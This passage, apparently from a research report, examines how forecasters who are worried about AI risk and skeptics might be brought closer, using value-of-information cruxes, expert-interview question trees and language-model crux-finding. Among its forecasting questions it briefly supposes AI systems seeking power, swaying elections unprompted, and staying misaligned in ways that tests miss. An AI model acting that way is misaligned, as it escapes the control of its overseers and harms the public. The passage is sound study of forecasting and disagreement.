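The compromise probability is 22.2%. The average disagreement afterwards is 0.222 × 0.696 + 0.778 × 0.401, or about 0.466, which is 5.35% less than the present 0.493. Rosenberg and colleagues reduce the 22.7-point gap by the same 5.35%, to 21.48 points.

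When the gaps in percentage points are averaged directly, the result is about 21.7 points, a reduction of 4.6%. This is slightly smaller than the reduction in D, because D also includes the gap in log odds, which moves in the same direction as the gap in points. If the testers don't find the abilities, the gap in points shrinks by 15% and D by 19%. If they do, the gap in points grows by 33% and D by 41%. Under the pair's compromise, the testers are three and a half times as likely not to find the abilities as to find them, so D's extra shrinkage affects the average more than its extra growth.

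This pair would converge only after a "no". A "yes" would drive them further apart, because Yael's estimate would rise by almost 8 points and Blake's by only 0.02. The median skeptic would react more strongly to a "yes", rising to 1%, about ten times the starting figure, but that would close less than one point of the gap. The two camps would converge mostly through the concerned participants lowering their estimates slightly after several years without these abilities appearing. Their median would fall from 25% to about 23% after a "no".

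The same question would reduce disagreement much more for some pairs. Flint, a skeptic, gave a "yes" a 1% chance, while Riley, a concerned participant, gave it 55%. Their starting estimates of catastrophe were 1.1% and 30%. The answer should remove 23% of their disagreement, more than for Blake and Yael, because Flint and Riley disagree far more about what the testers will find. For many other pairs the answer would make no difference, and for a few it would increase disagreement.

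Participants' reasons show that they imagined a "yes" very differently. Blake thought evaluators might pressure a model into behavior they could then count as alarming, and would have given a far lower probability to a model doing these things unprompted in the real world. This may explain why a "yes" would barely move Blake. James, another skeptic, said that a model might have the three abilities only weakly, and that people would probably improve their safeguards in response. But two other skeptics, Gus and Kim, would raise their forecasts to 5%, from 0.5% and 0.02% respectively. Kim feared that a single mistake could release an AI that worked like an undetectable virus.

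Ume, a concerned participant, would drop from 60% to 3% after a "yes". Ume reasoned that a powerful AI with bad intentions would hide its abilities until it could win, so one that openly demonstrated them would probably be safe. Ume also doubted that anyone would dare to run such a test on a dangerous system, and gave a "yes" only a 6% chance. To be consistent, Ume's estimate should rise to about 64% if the testers find nothing (a "no"). Another concerned participant would drop from 25% to 17% after a "yes", while five would rise by between 5 and 20 points. A "no" would therefore not reassure everyone in the concerned camp.

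The METR question is more useful to an onlooker than one would think from the 5%. If the testers find the abilities, the medians give a likelihood ratio of 25 to 1 in favor of the concerned group as forecasters of AI. A reader who had trusted the groups equally would then give the concerned group a 96% chance of being the better guide. If the testers don't find them, the ratio is 75/99, and the skeptics' chance rises only to 57%. A "yes" could therefore help a reader a great deal in deciding whom to trust, while leaving the two camps further apart than before.

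### Each camp's best cruxes

The table shows each group's highest-ranked questions by median VOI, except one that resolves in 2070. The first figure in each pair is the median P(C), and the second is the median P(U|C). For comparison, the groups' initial median estimates of catastrophe were 25% and 0.1%. VOI and VOD are percentages of the maximum.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: P(C), P(U\|C) | VOI | Skeptics: P(C), P(U\|C) | VOI | VOD |
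|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20%, 6% | 2.43 | 3%, 0.10% | 0 | −10.33 |
| Two major powers declare war on each other for at least a year | 11.5%, 40% | 2.04 | 2%, 0.20% | 0 | 2.11 |
| Most people who have thought carefully about alignment accept a theoretical solution | 5%, 2% | 1.51 | 5%, 0.10% | 0.01 | −1.95 |
| METR or a similar body finds the three abilities | 25%, 25% | 1.35 | 1%, 1% | 0.90 | 5.35 |
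| The tournament's median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 30%, 28% | 0.43 | 5%, 1% | 1.15 | 0.57 |
| Top superforecasters give a 90% chance that technology able to cause human extinction will exist by 2100 | 40%, 25% | 0 | 20%, 0.75% | 0.45 | 0 |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI after it seeks power | 30%, 30% | 0.38 | 5%, 0.20% | 0.04 | 2.01 |
| AI deliberately sways a democratic election without human direction | 2%, 20% | 0.09 | 0.3%, 1% | 0.03 | −0.04 |
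| The US and China join a well-informed body that sets AI safety standards | 25%, 17% | 0.71 | 15%, 0.10% | 0.03 | −0.93 |

Each figure is a separate median, so a row doesn't describe any one person. In the METR row, for example, the concerned group's median doesn't change after a "yes" because some members would become more worried and others less.

Each group would learn most if its own kind of expert changed their minds, although concerned participants would also give some weight to superforecasters doing so. Gus said alignment researchers seemed to think very differently, so if they couldn't persuade Gus now, there was no reason to follow them later, though that would depend on why they had changed their minds.

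These top-ranked questions are also the least helpful for settling the dispute. An outsider can learn from them whom each camp trusts, but not what evidence would persuade those people. If every superforecaster were waiting for the others to become worried, none would need to examine an AI system.

Among the other cruxes, progress on alignment would greatly reassure the concerned participants. Skeptics would become more concerned if they saw weapons capable of causing extinction or an AI that actually seized power. Rosenberg and colleagues found no overlap between the two camps' lists of cruxes, but that result depends on the measure. They ranked questions by median VOI, which puts the METR question eighth for the skeptics. It comes second when ranked by percent of maximum VOI.

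The most divergent question was whether alignment researchers would halve their estimates. Riley started at 30% and would fall to 15% if they did, but rise to about 34% if they didn't. The skeptic Claire started at 0.0000001% and would stay there either way. Riley gave a halving a 20% chance and Claire gave it 1%, which makes the compromise about 5%. The researchers therefore most likely won't halve their estimates and Riley will become more worried, so the pair's disagreement should grow by about 10%. Claire's starting figure seems to have been a typo, because the only skeptic who started there later corrected it to 0.0001%. With the corrected figure, the disagreement would still grow by about 11%.

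Since skeptics hardly move in percentage points, whether a question brings a pair together depends mostly on the pessimist. It does so if the skeptic gives a higher probability than the pessimist does to the answer that would reassure the pessimist. The METR question has this effect, because skeptics expect a "no" and a "no" would reassure most pessimists. The question about alignment researchers has the opposite effect, as did one with a VOD of −7.1% about whether the United States would adopt at least four of 12 AI policies suggested by Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy. Every concerned participant would be less worried if it did, but the median skeptic gave this only a 15% chance, compared with 65% among the concerned.

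### Questions that moved neither camp

Six questions had no value of information for the median person in either group:

- whether the US economy would grow by an average of at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030
- whether AI alone would write at least five published academic reviews and five top-ten apps
- whether the US government would require tests of AI systems before their release
- whether Democrats and Republicans would differ at least twofold in how many see AI as a top priority
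- whether researchers would publish at least four peer-reviewed examples of instrumental convergence, the tendency of AI systems with different goals to seek the same means, such as resources and survival
- whether at least 40% of a panel of biologists, neuroscientists and other experts would agree that most sufficiently intelligent agents behave this way

More than half of the participants in each group considered 4% economic growth irrelevant to AI risk. Several weren't convinced that AI would be the cause, and others noted that the United States had grown this fast in the late 1990s. One participant thought that rapid growth from AI could be a good sign, because it would mean people had controlled AI well enough to profit from it, or a bad sign, because it would mean AI had become so capable.

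The questions about instrumental convergence probably failed because of their wording. Both groups considered the idea important, and related questions such as METR's did better. But Ume thought four published examples would be easy to produce, and Wesley, another concerned participant, said the answer depended so much on the judge that the forecast was "essentially meaningless".

A question can test the two camps even if the answer matters to neither. The median concerned participant gave an 80% chance that the government would require testing by 2030, and the median skeptic gave 10%. If the requirement is in place by then, the likelihood ratio is 8 to 1 in favor of the concerned group. If it isn't, the ratio is 4.5 to 1 in favor of the skeptics, which is much stronger evidence for them than a "no" from METR. But either result would mostly show which group understands American politics,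 and a reader would need some reason to think that group also understands AI.

### Why very low estimates can hardly move

As the opening section explained, a coherent skeptic at 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance to ever reaching 1%, which limits how well any question can do among skeptics. The maximum VOI is 0.0034 for someone at 0.1%, compared with 0.24 for someone at 25%, so raw VOI makes almost every question look useless to skeptics. Expressing VOI as a percentage of the maximum largely corrects for this floor effect. By that measure, the median VOI of participants' best questions was 9.5% among skeptics and 5.3% among the concerned group. Both figures are probably too high, since the best of more than 30 hurried answers is likely to be one that came out large by chance.

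One skeptic discovered the floor effect during the study. Their forecast started at 0.000001%. On a call, they said there was perhaps a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change it, almost certainly upward. They then realized that their present forecast must be too low and raised it tenfold. Later they raised it tenfold again, "with frankly very little in the way of logic".

The floor effect only partly explains why skeptics expected to learn so little. They also didn't expect any of their red flags to occur by 2030. Red flags are the researchers' term for events that would greatly increase a forecaster's estimate, however unlikely those events are. One was METR finding the three abilities, which would raise the median skeptic's estimate to 1%. The median skeptic could coherently have given that finding up to a 10% chance, but gave it only 1%. Other red flags for skeptics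 included an AI that swayed an election and two AI disasters in a row, the second more deadly or costly than the first.

The concerned group expected the skeptics to be surprised. Rosenberg and colleagues recalculated the skeptics' VOI using the concerned group's probability for each event, but kept the skeptics' own forecasts of how they would change their minds. The METR question rose from eighth place to second, and its median VOI grew more than a hundredfold. The researchers suggest that a large difference like this is an opportunity for a bet, because one group thinks the other is underestimating how surprised it will be.

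Raw VOI is also unstable. When the institute surveyed the public, it found that the way a question is asked can change very small estimates about a millionfold. Percent of maximum is steadier. If a skeptic at 1% divided all their estimates of catastrophe by a thousand, the percentage for a typical good crux would fall by only about half.

### How far to trust the answers

The figures for catastrophe if an event didn't happen came from a formula that the researchers applied to each participant's other three answers:

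P(U|not C) = [P(U) − P(C) × P(U|C)] / [1 − P(C)]

Calculating the fourth answer from the other three saves time, but any careless error in those three carries over and can become larger. Suppose someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 25%, the chance of an event at 65%, and the chance of catastrophe if the event happens at 20%. Their calculated chance of catastrophe if the event doesn't happen is 34%. If they had said 22% instead of 20%, it would be 31%. On the question about superforecasters, the calculated median for skeptics after a "no" was 0.02%, a fifth of their starting median. Nobody asked the skeptics whether they would be that much less worried if other people didn't change their minds.

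The formula can also give a negative probability, which means that the answers contradict each other. The researchers asked participants to fix such answers, and dropped the six sets, out of 647, that remained inconsistent. They dropped another seven that implied catastrophe was impossible or certain if the event didn't happen. Losing 2% of the sets is a good result, but participants can give consistent answers without thinking carefully.

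Four of the 13 dropped sets came from the question about superforecasters, more than from any other question. This was the skeptics' top-ranked crux, and the floor effect makes it easy to get wrong. A skeptic at 0.1% might naturally say they would move to 5% if most superforecasters did. To be consistent, they could then give that event at most a 2% chance, but the median skeptic gave it 5%.

Each group had only 11 people, so the rankings are partly luck. To see how much, the researchers repeatedly drew new groups of 11 from the original participants, allowing the same person to appear more than once, and ranked the questions again. The concerned group's question about alignment researchers stayed near the top. The skeptics' question about superforecasters ranked above any given other question in about 75% of the new groups. Below the top few questions, the skeptics' ranking was mostly noise.

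Three topics appeared in both the ten-minute and the hour-long questions, which allows a rough check on whether the quick answers were reliable. One was a pair of AI disasters, the first killing 10,000 people or doing $1 billion in damage and the second killing 100,000 or doing $10 billion. The median concerned participant put the risk of existential catastrophe if this happened at 37% after ten minutes and 17% after an hour. The event went from one of the group's worst red flags to mildly reassuring, perhaps because participants now thought that such disasters would provoke a serious response. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%, so neither median represents a shared view.

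Results for the question about Muehlhauser's policies changed just as much. The hour-long version was slightly stricter, requiring at least five policies instead of four, yet the skeptics' median probability rose from 15% to 50%, while the concerned group's fell from 65% to 36%. The VOD went from −7.1% to almost zero, so a question that had looked like one of the most divergent no longer divided the camps on average. The METR question's VOD was more stable, at 5.7% for the short version and 5.35% for the long one, even though the concerned group's median probability fell from 40% to 25%. It is therefore the best supported of the study's cruxes, although the second result is not independent confirmation because it came from the same 22 people.

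Participants could also read the conditional questions in two ways. Suppose they were asked for the probability of catastrophe if the government passed strict AI laws. They could consider whether the laws themselves would make people safer (a causal reading) or what the world would probably be like if such laws existed (an evidential reading). Governments might pass such laws only because AI had already become frightening, so someone could favor the laws and still be more worried on hearing that they had passed. Rosenberg and colleagues believe that most participants used the evidential reading. That reading is the right one for predicting changes of mind, but it makes the results unsuitable for judging which policies would reduce the risk.

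The two readings are especially hard to separate in the question that the concerned group found most informative, which asked whether world output would grow by more than 15% in some year by 2070. The question was worth 8.9% of the maximum to the median concerned participant. But of the 22 participants, ten would be more worried by such growth, eight would be less worried, and four wouldn't change their estimates.

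Vincent, a concerned participant, put the risk of catastrophe at 60% with this growth and 14% without it, because an AI that could transform the economy would probably be capable of destroying the world. Stella, from the same camp, put it at 1% with the growth and 20% without it. She had noticed that the question's rules excluded anything produced by AI outside human control, so a "yes" would mean that people had built extremely powerful AI and kept control of it. Vincent now puts the risk at 30% and Stella at 10%, so growth this fast would widen the gap between their forecasts from 20 points to 59.

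Participants in this study can learn by 2030 whether an event happened, but not whether they were right about its effect on the risk by 2100. They therefore get less feedback than forecasters in an ordinary tournament, who see which of their predictions came true. The researchers can ask the same people for new estimates after each event and compare these with their 2023 conditional forecasts. This checks only the forecast for the outcome that occurred, and a participant may have changed their mind for another reason in the meantime.

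## Finding more informative questions: expert interviews and language models

The best convergent crux in the 2023 study would close only about 5% of a typical pair's disagreement, but better questions may exist. In May 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute began interviewing experts to find them, and McCaslin and colleagues published the results in August 2024. They call their method the conditional tree because the interviewer draws future events as branches, each of which changes the estimate for the ultimate question. Other researchers have since looked for cruxes with language models, which is much cheaper.

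### How an interview becomes a tree

The institute interviewed 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. It promised $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the most informative questions.

The interviewer begins with the ultimate question, which here was whether AI will cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100. The interviewee gives a probability, and the interviewer asks what could happen by an early date, usually 2030, that would raise it most. The interviewee must think the event is at least 10% likely. After five or ten minutes of suggestions, the interviewee picks the best one, or joins several with "and" or "or", and says what their estimate would be if it happened. The interviewer adds this to the drawing, and they repeat the process for 2050 and then 2070, looking for stronger signs of danger each time. People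 who expected powerful AI soon could choose earlier dates, and some who were already very worried looked for reassuring events instead.

One interviewee, to judge by the labels on the questions, gave this sequence:

1. By 2030, AI locks many people out of some important part of public administration, for example by putting them on a blacklist, and the response is inadequate.
2. By 2050, powerful AI systems control much of the physical world, with lethal results, and the response is again inadequate.
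3. By 2070, nobody has built an aligned AI with general abilities like a human's.

None of these is a forecasting question yet, because an outsider couldn't settle any of them. After the interview, the institute's staff rewrote them so that one could. They drafted several versions of each question, looked for ways it could resolve yes or no for the wrong reason, and adjusted the thresholds so that neither answer was too unlikely. They finished with 75 questions.

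Eight superforecasters, all of whom had been skeptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration, then rated the questions. They spent about a minute on each of the 75 questions and about 20 minutes on each of the most promising. Eleven concerned experts rated a few questions each, so only four to six of them saw any one question.

To build a tree with several levels, the researchers also need to know how the events combine. Seven of the superforecasters estimated the probability of each of the 16 possible combinations of four events, and the probability of extinction given each combination. A simplified version of their tree has two of the events. In one, experts conclude by 2030 that small groups will be able to make a pathogen that threatens human extinction. In the other, AI kills over a million people by 2050 and the world responds badly. The superforecasters' average estimate of extinction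 was initially 0.94%. They gave a 2.82% chance that both events would happen, which would raise the estimate to 6.21%. If neither happened, it would fall by about half. If all four events happened, it would rise to about 10%, and if none of the four did, it would fall to about 0.3%.

Multiplying 2.82% by 6.21% gives about 0.18%, which is almost a fifth of the 0.94%. These forecasters therefore thought that almost a fifth of the risk lay in a future they gave less than a 3% chance. But their estimates varied widely, and one person, who had recently moved from 1% to 4.2%, accounts for almost two-thirds of the average.

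### The comparison with popular questions

McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of the interview questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. They scored each question by its value of information as a percentage of the maximum, averaged over the superforecasters. Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than every platform question. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions (p = .025). Among those that resolve later, they were 11 times as informative, but with so few questions and raters this difference could have been chance (p = .10).

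The best interview question, on a million deaths and a bad response, scored 6.34%. The best platform question, on whether OpenAI would announce by the end of June 2027 that it had solved the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, scored 0.28%. Popular questions about AI-made films and about language models playing chess scored 0.00%.

The comparison favored the interview questions. The platforms' users write and choose questions that interest them, and nobody had asked them for questions that would predict extinction. The researchers also chose most of the 13 because they had looked promising in the one-minute round, whereas they selected the platform questions by popularity. As a check, they included two interview questions drawn at random from the bottom half, which scored 0.26% and 0.02%, no better than the platform questions. The study therefore supports interviewing people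 and then discarding most of what they suggest, but it can't show how much the interviews contributed on their own.

Luck in choosing interviewees may also matter. The sequence above produced the superforecasters' favorite question for each period and the experts' favorite for 2030 and for the later years. If the labels are reliable, all of the top questions came from a single interview out of 24.

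### What precise wording costs

The interviewee's first event became a question about "administrative disempowerment". It resolves yes if, by 2030, AI systems in some country do at least one of the following:

- keep at least 1% of the population from a significant part of their money for a year, or freeze domestic assets worth at least 0.5% of GDP for a year
- keep at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election, in a liberal democracy
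- restrict the movement of more than 3% of residents for three months
- restrict lawful internet use for more than 10% of the population for three months
- legally bar more than 5% of citizens from certain housing or jobs for a year

An outsider could probably resolve this question, but it covers events the interviewee may not have had in mind. According to the question's notes, British banks froze nearly 800,000 accounts in one year over suspected financial crime. That is equivalent to about 1% of the population, so fraud-detection software could come close to meeting the first condition. An AI age check that kept children off social media might meet the condition about the internet.

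The staff also left out the interviewee's condition that the response to the warning be inadequate. After the study appeared, a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum asked why experts thought extinction more than twice as likely with such a warning as without one, since a warning might frighten governments into acting. The Forecasting Research Institute replied that very few experts had answered, and that they may have doubted that this kind of harm would provoke a useful reaction. It added that in the 2023 study, the concerned group had become less worried when asked about deadly AI disasters, largely for the reader's reason. Unless the question specifies that the response fails, two people who agree about how dangerous AI is can still answer differently because one trusts governments more.

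The question about a million deaths keeps the condition, which makes it complex. It resolves yes if, by 2050, AI systems kill more than a million people within a year, no human in nominal control intended it, and a panel of experts later finds the response ineffective. "Ineffective" means that, within two years, the world has cut the chance of a similar disaster in the next three years by less than 10%. The interviewee hadn't specified a number of deaths, but under the final wording, an AI-caused war that killed 900,000 people wouldn't count. The superforecasters gave the question only a 6% chance of resolving yes.

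### What each group wanted to know

Both groups ranked administrative disempowerment first among the questions for 2030. The experts would raise their estimate of extinction from 17% to about 32% if it happened. The groups disagreed about several other questions, shown here with their average scores as a percentage of the maximum:

| Event | Superforecasters | Concerned experts |
|---|---|---|
| No aligned general AI exists by 2070 | 0.37 | 14.71 |
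| AI matches human intelligence before 2040 | 0.14 | 4.19 |
| Experts think by 2030 that small groups will be able to make extinction-level pathogens | 1.37 | 0.18 |

The superforecasters mostly wanted evidence of concrete harm or of the means to cause it. Experts also valued evidence of harm, but learned more from questions about alignment and how capable AI had become. This matches the 2023 study, though the groups are so small that chance could explain much of the pattern.

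The absence of aligned AI in 2070 would also divide the two groups, on average making experts more worried and superforecasters slightly less worried. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took it as a sign that nobody had built general AI.

The experts found the later questions far more informative. Questions resolving between 2040 and 2070 scored 5.9% on average, compared with 0.63% for those resolving by 2030 (p = .043). By their estimates, the experts would learn little this decade even from questions designed to reveal danger early, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to settle the dispute soon.

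### How far to trust the ratings

The ninefold advantage comes entirely from ratings by skeptical superforecasters, since the experts rated only two of the platform questions. The experts who supplied the interview questions were mostly on the other side, with 13 of the 21 putting the risk of extinction above 10% and only one putting it below 1%. A question that a worried expert finds informative could easily seem irrelevant to a skeptic, so it is somewhat impressive that the interview questions did well with these raters.

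But the top scores depend on very few people. One superforecaster gave administrative disempowerment only a 0.5% chance, but would raise their forecast of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. Half of the extinction risk this person forecast therefore came from scenarios in which that event happens, so the question got 25% of the maximum score from them. Without this person, the average would drop from 3.55% to about 0.5%. The score for a million deaths also depended heavily on one strong opinion. These averages therefore aren't comparable with the medians in the previous section, which a single rater can't raise this way.

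The same superforecaster had given administrative disempowerment a score of only 1.8% in the one-minute round, with identical wording. Across all the 2030 questions, the one-minute scores barely correlated with the 20-minute scores (0.03). Every superforecaster who answered a question about whether revenue from deep learning would double every two years at first gave it zero value, but it later ranked second. People may answer better with more time, but if so, the one-minute round was a poor way to choose which questions should get more time.

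As in the 2023 study, these scores are also people's predictions of how their own views would change, which nobody can check until the questions start to resolve in 2030.

The work was also slow. Experts gladly gave interviews but were much less willing to rate questions afterwards. For most purposes, McCaslin and colleagues recommend shorter interviews that each produce only one or two finished questions, and they suggest that language models could do some of the writing or filtering.

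### Putting the questions to the public

In August 2024, McCaslin and colleagues opened a Metaculus series with the ultimate question, four of the most informative indicators, and four conditional pairs, each linking the ultimate question to one indicator. They also posted similar questions on Manifold.

A conditional pair asks how likely one event (the child) is if another event (the parent) happens, and how likely it is if the parent doesn't happen. In the example Metaculus (2023) used to introduce the format, its users gave Alphabet, Google's owner, a 56% chance of falling below $1 trillion in value by 2025 if Microsoft's Bing gained at least 5% of the search market by March 2024, and a 44% chance if it didn't. Once the parent resolves, Metaculus drops the forecast for the condition that didn't come true, and it scores the other forecast as usual when the child resolves.

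This works well for share prices but badly for extinction. Suppose a forecaster records what they would believe after administrative disempowerment. The superforecasters gave that event an average chance of 16% by 2030, so if they are right, Metaculus will probably discard the forecast. Even if the event happens, nobody can reward the forecaster for correctly predicting extinction.

The pairs could still be useful much sooner, because the forecasts for the parent events can be scored when those events come due. Readers can then check whether the public's estimate of extinction moves to the level recorded for that outcome. The institute hoped to compare the public's answers with those in its study, but it doesn't seem to have published a comparison. So far, the pairs provide a dated public record but no evidence that the questions change people's minds.

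### Searching podcasts for root disagreements

*Conditional Trees* needed experts who would agree to be interviewed, while *Why They Disagree* uses existing public statements. Its September 2026 revision covers 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast. Two language models independently break each speaker's argument into premises, including some unstated ones, and a third combines their answers. The models then look for incompatible premises between optimists and pessimists, even if the speakers never met. They count a disagreement as a root if it would remain after the others were settled.

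On existential risk, the models compared 9,182 pairs of arguments and classified 82% as having contradictory conclusions. About 40% of the root disagreements were about cause and effect, 26% about what will happen, 19% about present facts, and 11% about values. This supports the impression from the 2023 study that the camps mostly disagree about how AI will develop rather than about what would be good.

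One pair consists of Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer who thinks the danger exaggerated, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks that nobody can control superintelligence permanently. Both regard extinction as unacceptable. The models traced their disagreement to three roots:

- whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up
- whether many well-behaved AI systems could make a catastrophic failure recoverable
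- whether the usual pattern, in which people find countermeasures to new technologies, applies when there is no second chance

These questions are good starting points for an interview, but nobody could register them yet because they have no dates, thresholds or probabilities, and neither man has agreed that they are his cruxes. Christiano's attempts to measure takeoff speed show how much work even the first question would need. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of 200 extracted arguments. This suggests that the models can summarize what people said, but it doesn't show that LeCun or Yampolskiy would change his mind if the answer to one of these questions contradicted his view.

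### Whether a model can name its own cruxes

Asking a language model directly for its cruxes would take even less work. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, using 59 college basketball games and 15 events from Metaculus. They first asked a model which factual questions its forecasts would disagree on. Then they had a model forecast each event many times, compared the forecasts in pairs, and extracted the facts they actually disagreed on. For the basketball games, every forecast used the same scouting reports, so the differences came from the models rather than from new searches.

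The cruxes the model predicted were mostly about different subjects from the ones that divided its forecasts. For one game, the model predicted that free throws would matter, but its forecasts diverged over whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier match. The researchers pooled up to 25 cruxes of each kind, grouped those that meant the same thing, and counted the groups that contained both kinds. In basketball, these made up 13.4% of the groups, compared with 39.2% when the researchers shuffled the labels at random. On the Metaculus events, the proportion was 39.9%, compared with 70.9%.

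Extracting cruxes from one finished forecast worked better. In basketball the overlap was 18.8%, still below the 25.1% expected by chance, but on the Metaculus events it was about the same as for a random sample.

The main tests used small, cheap models, and the model that predicted the Metaculus cruxes was given only the question, while the forecasters could search the web. Reber and colleagues also gave every crux equal weight, so the cruxes the models missed may have been mostly unimportant. Nobody has run the same test on people, but the 2023 participants who misjudged how much political attention would change their views may have had a similar problem.

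The method produces yes-or-no questions, but many are about facts that someone could look up today, such as the turnovers in a past match, so there is nothing to predict. If a crux is about the future, somebody would still have to turn it into a registered forecast. The comparison was also between forecasts by the same model, but researchers could apply the method to the reasons that members of rival camps write down. This might uncover assumptions that neither camp would think to mention in an interview.

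### Scoring a crux by what the market does

In *CruxBench*, Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026) had language models write questions, called cruxes, that could be scored. They gave eight models recent news about each of 293 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. For each market question, each model wrote one crux that should resolve within a given 30-day period. A separate model found out when and how each crux had resolved, and the researchers measured how far the market price moved from the day before its resolution to the day after.

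This is the same value of information as before, but calculated from changes in belief that actually happened. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 0.016 bits, equivalent to a price moving from 50% to about 57%. A moment chosen at random scored 0.007 bits, or a move to 55%, and the best moment in hindsight scored 0.129 bits, or a move to 71%. The models wrote resolvable questions between 86% and 95% of the time, so their main weakness was choosing what to ask. Scores were closely correlated with general ability, so the stronger models released since probably do better.

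Wording made a large difference here too. In one market, traders bet on whether any of the jewels stolen from the Louvre in 2025 would be returned by the end of the year. Claude's question was whether the police would identify or arrest a suspect, and the price moved by 0.135 bits when they arrested two people. The question from another model, DeepSeek-V3.1, also required a suspect to be charged. The charges came four days later, when traders had already taken the arrests into account, and the price moved by only 0.002 bits.

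The price could have moved for other reasons on the same day, so Dai and colleagues trust only averages over many questions. A bigger obstacle to using the method for AI risk is that traders couldn't collect winnings from a bet on extinction either, so the price would be a poor measure of what they believe. Researchers could instead use markets on nearer events that both camps consider important, but the camps would first have to agree on which events those are.

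## The authors of AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology state what they agree on

In July 2025, writers from both sides of the AI debate met at a workshop that CSET hosted. They spent two days looking for events in the next few years on which they strongly disagreed, and were surprised to find none. Several of them then wrote down what they agreed on, and the magazine Asterisk published the result in November 2025.

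### Two accounts of the next decade

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander et al., 2025) predicts that superhuman AI will change the world more over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution did. Its scenario, published in April 2025, describes companies that automate their programming, then their AI research, and reach superintelligence during 2027. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project to write the scenario. Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the superforecaster Eli Lifland were co-authors. They considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, but their median dates were somewhat later.

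Two weeks after *AI 2027*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published the essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to be as important as electricity or the internet, and to spread about as gradually. A new ability first has to become a product, then people have to learn to use it, and finally organizations and laws have to adapt, which takes decades. Factory owners gained little from just replacing their steam engines with electric generators, and it took about 40 years to discover that electricity let them rearrange the whole factory. Narayanan and Kapoor are much closer to the skeptical camp, because they think people can control AI without solving alignment, and that this isn't especially hard. But they don't call themselves AI skeptics, and they consider probabilities of existential risk too unreliable to guide policy.

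Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, disputed six of the essay's theses in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. One was that AI will spread slowly because people are careful with it. The group argued that the boldest users set the pace. It cited a study which found that 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, even though hospitals may still lack a good AI tool for predicting sepsis.

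Narayanan and Kapoor think such figures are misleading. In a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they cited an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The two groups therefore disagree even about how much doctors use AI now, and would need to agree on how to measure it before they could bet on its future use.

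### Sorting the eleven claims

The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini brought the two groups together and wrote the first draft of Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Kokotajlo, Larsen, Lifland, Narayanan and Kapoor revised it until it represented their views. Much of it depends on the term "strong AGI", which they define as AI that can learn, adapt, work independently and coordinate at least as well as the best humans. Such a system could do almost everything people can do, faster and more cheaply.

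The article makes 11 claims. Three are unconditional predictions, two are about what to expect with or without strong AGI, and six are mainly about policy. The table covers the first five and splits one into its parts.

| Claim | Date | Measurable criterion | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unconditional** | | | |
| AI outscores human experts on all the benchmarks in three named technical reports | 2027 or 2028 | Yes | "Possible" |
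| AI still can't reliably do simple tasks such as booking a flight | End of 2029 | No error rate | None would be "that surprised" |
| Strong AGI hasn't arrived | Start of 2029 | A definition but no test | "Probably"; one side gives medians |
| People still do most jobs, and AI can't independently discover new science | Early 2029 | No | "Probably" for the general picture |
| AI is at least as big a deal as the internet | None | No | None |
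| **Conditional** | | | |
| Without strong AGI, AI remains a normal technology and speeds up research, but "not dramatically" | Until strong AGI | No threshold | None |
| If strong AGI is developed and deployed soon, the world won't be normal | Within ten years | No | Stated as certain |

The benchmark claim comes closest to a registered forecast. Anyone can look up the tests in the reports on GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, and the authors specify that a single AI system should be able to beat the experts under the same rules. But they say only that this is possible by 2027 or 2028, so they wouldn't be wrong if it didn't happen. They also disagree about what beating the experts would show. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI could solve every problem in a programming benchmark and still be unable to replace a programmer. Kokotajlo's group agrees that there is a gap between doing well on benchmarks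 and doing the job, but thinks it is smaller, and treats some of the tests as important evidence of how soon AI will automate AI research.

The claim about booking flights is also only about what wouldn't surprise the authors. Their real disagreement is in a footnote, where Kokotajlo's group expects AI to overcome these failures within ten years, and plausibly within five, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to take much longer. This would make a good forecasting question if both sides agreed on an error rate, such as one wrong booking in a thousand, and gave their probabilities.

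Only one side gives numerical forecasts, and only for the claim about strong AGI. In November 2025, Kokotajlo's median date was 2030, Larsen's was 2033 and Lifland's was 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor gave no median, but they expect humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

The five authors agreed on policy more easily because they didn't have to settle when strong AGI would arrive. They want governments to build technical expertise, and AI companies to accept independent audits and report on safety. They also want to protect whistleblowers, encourage the spread of useful AI, and keep current AI systems from controlling nuclear weapons, data centers or government decisions.

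Two of the policy claims include predictions. One is that AI systems will remain misaligned on the current path, often in ways that tests miss. The other is that rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous, so governments should watch for it. The groups still disagree about how much alignment matters. Narayanan and Kapoor consider it one useful safeguard among several, while Kokotajlo's group expects the other safeguards to fail once AI becomes superhuman.

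### What they still disagree about

The two sides agree on what strong AGI would mean, but this agreement follows almost from the definition. A system that learns and switches tasks better than any human would already have overcome most of the obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. Like the first invented pair in the opening section, the two sides seem to disagree only about whether strong AGI will arrive within ten years, but learning the answer may not bring them together.

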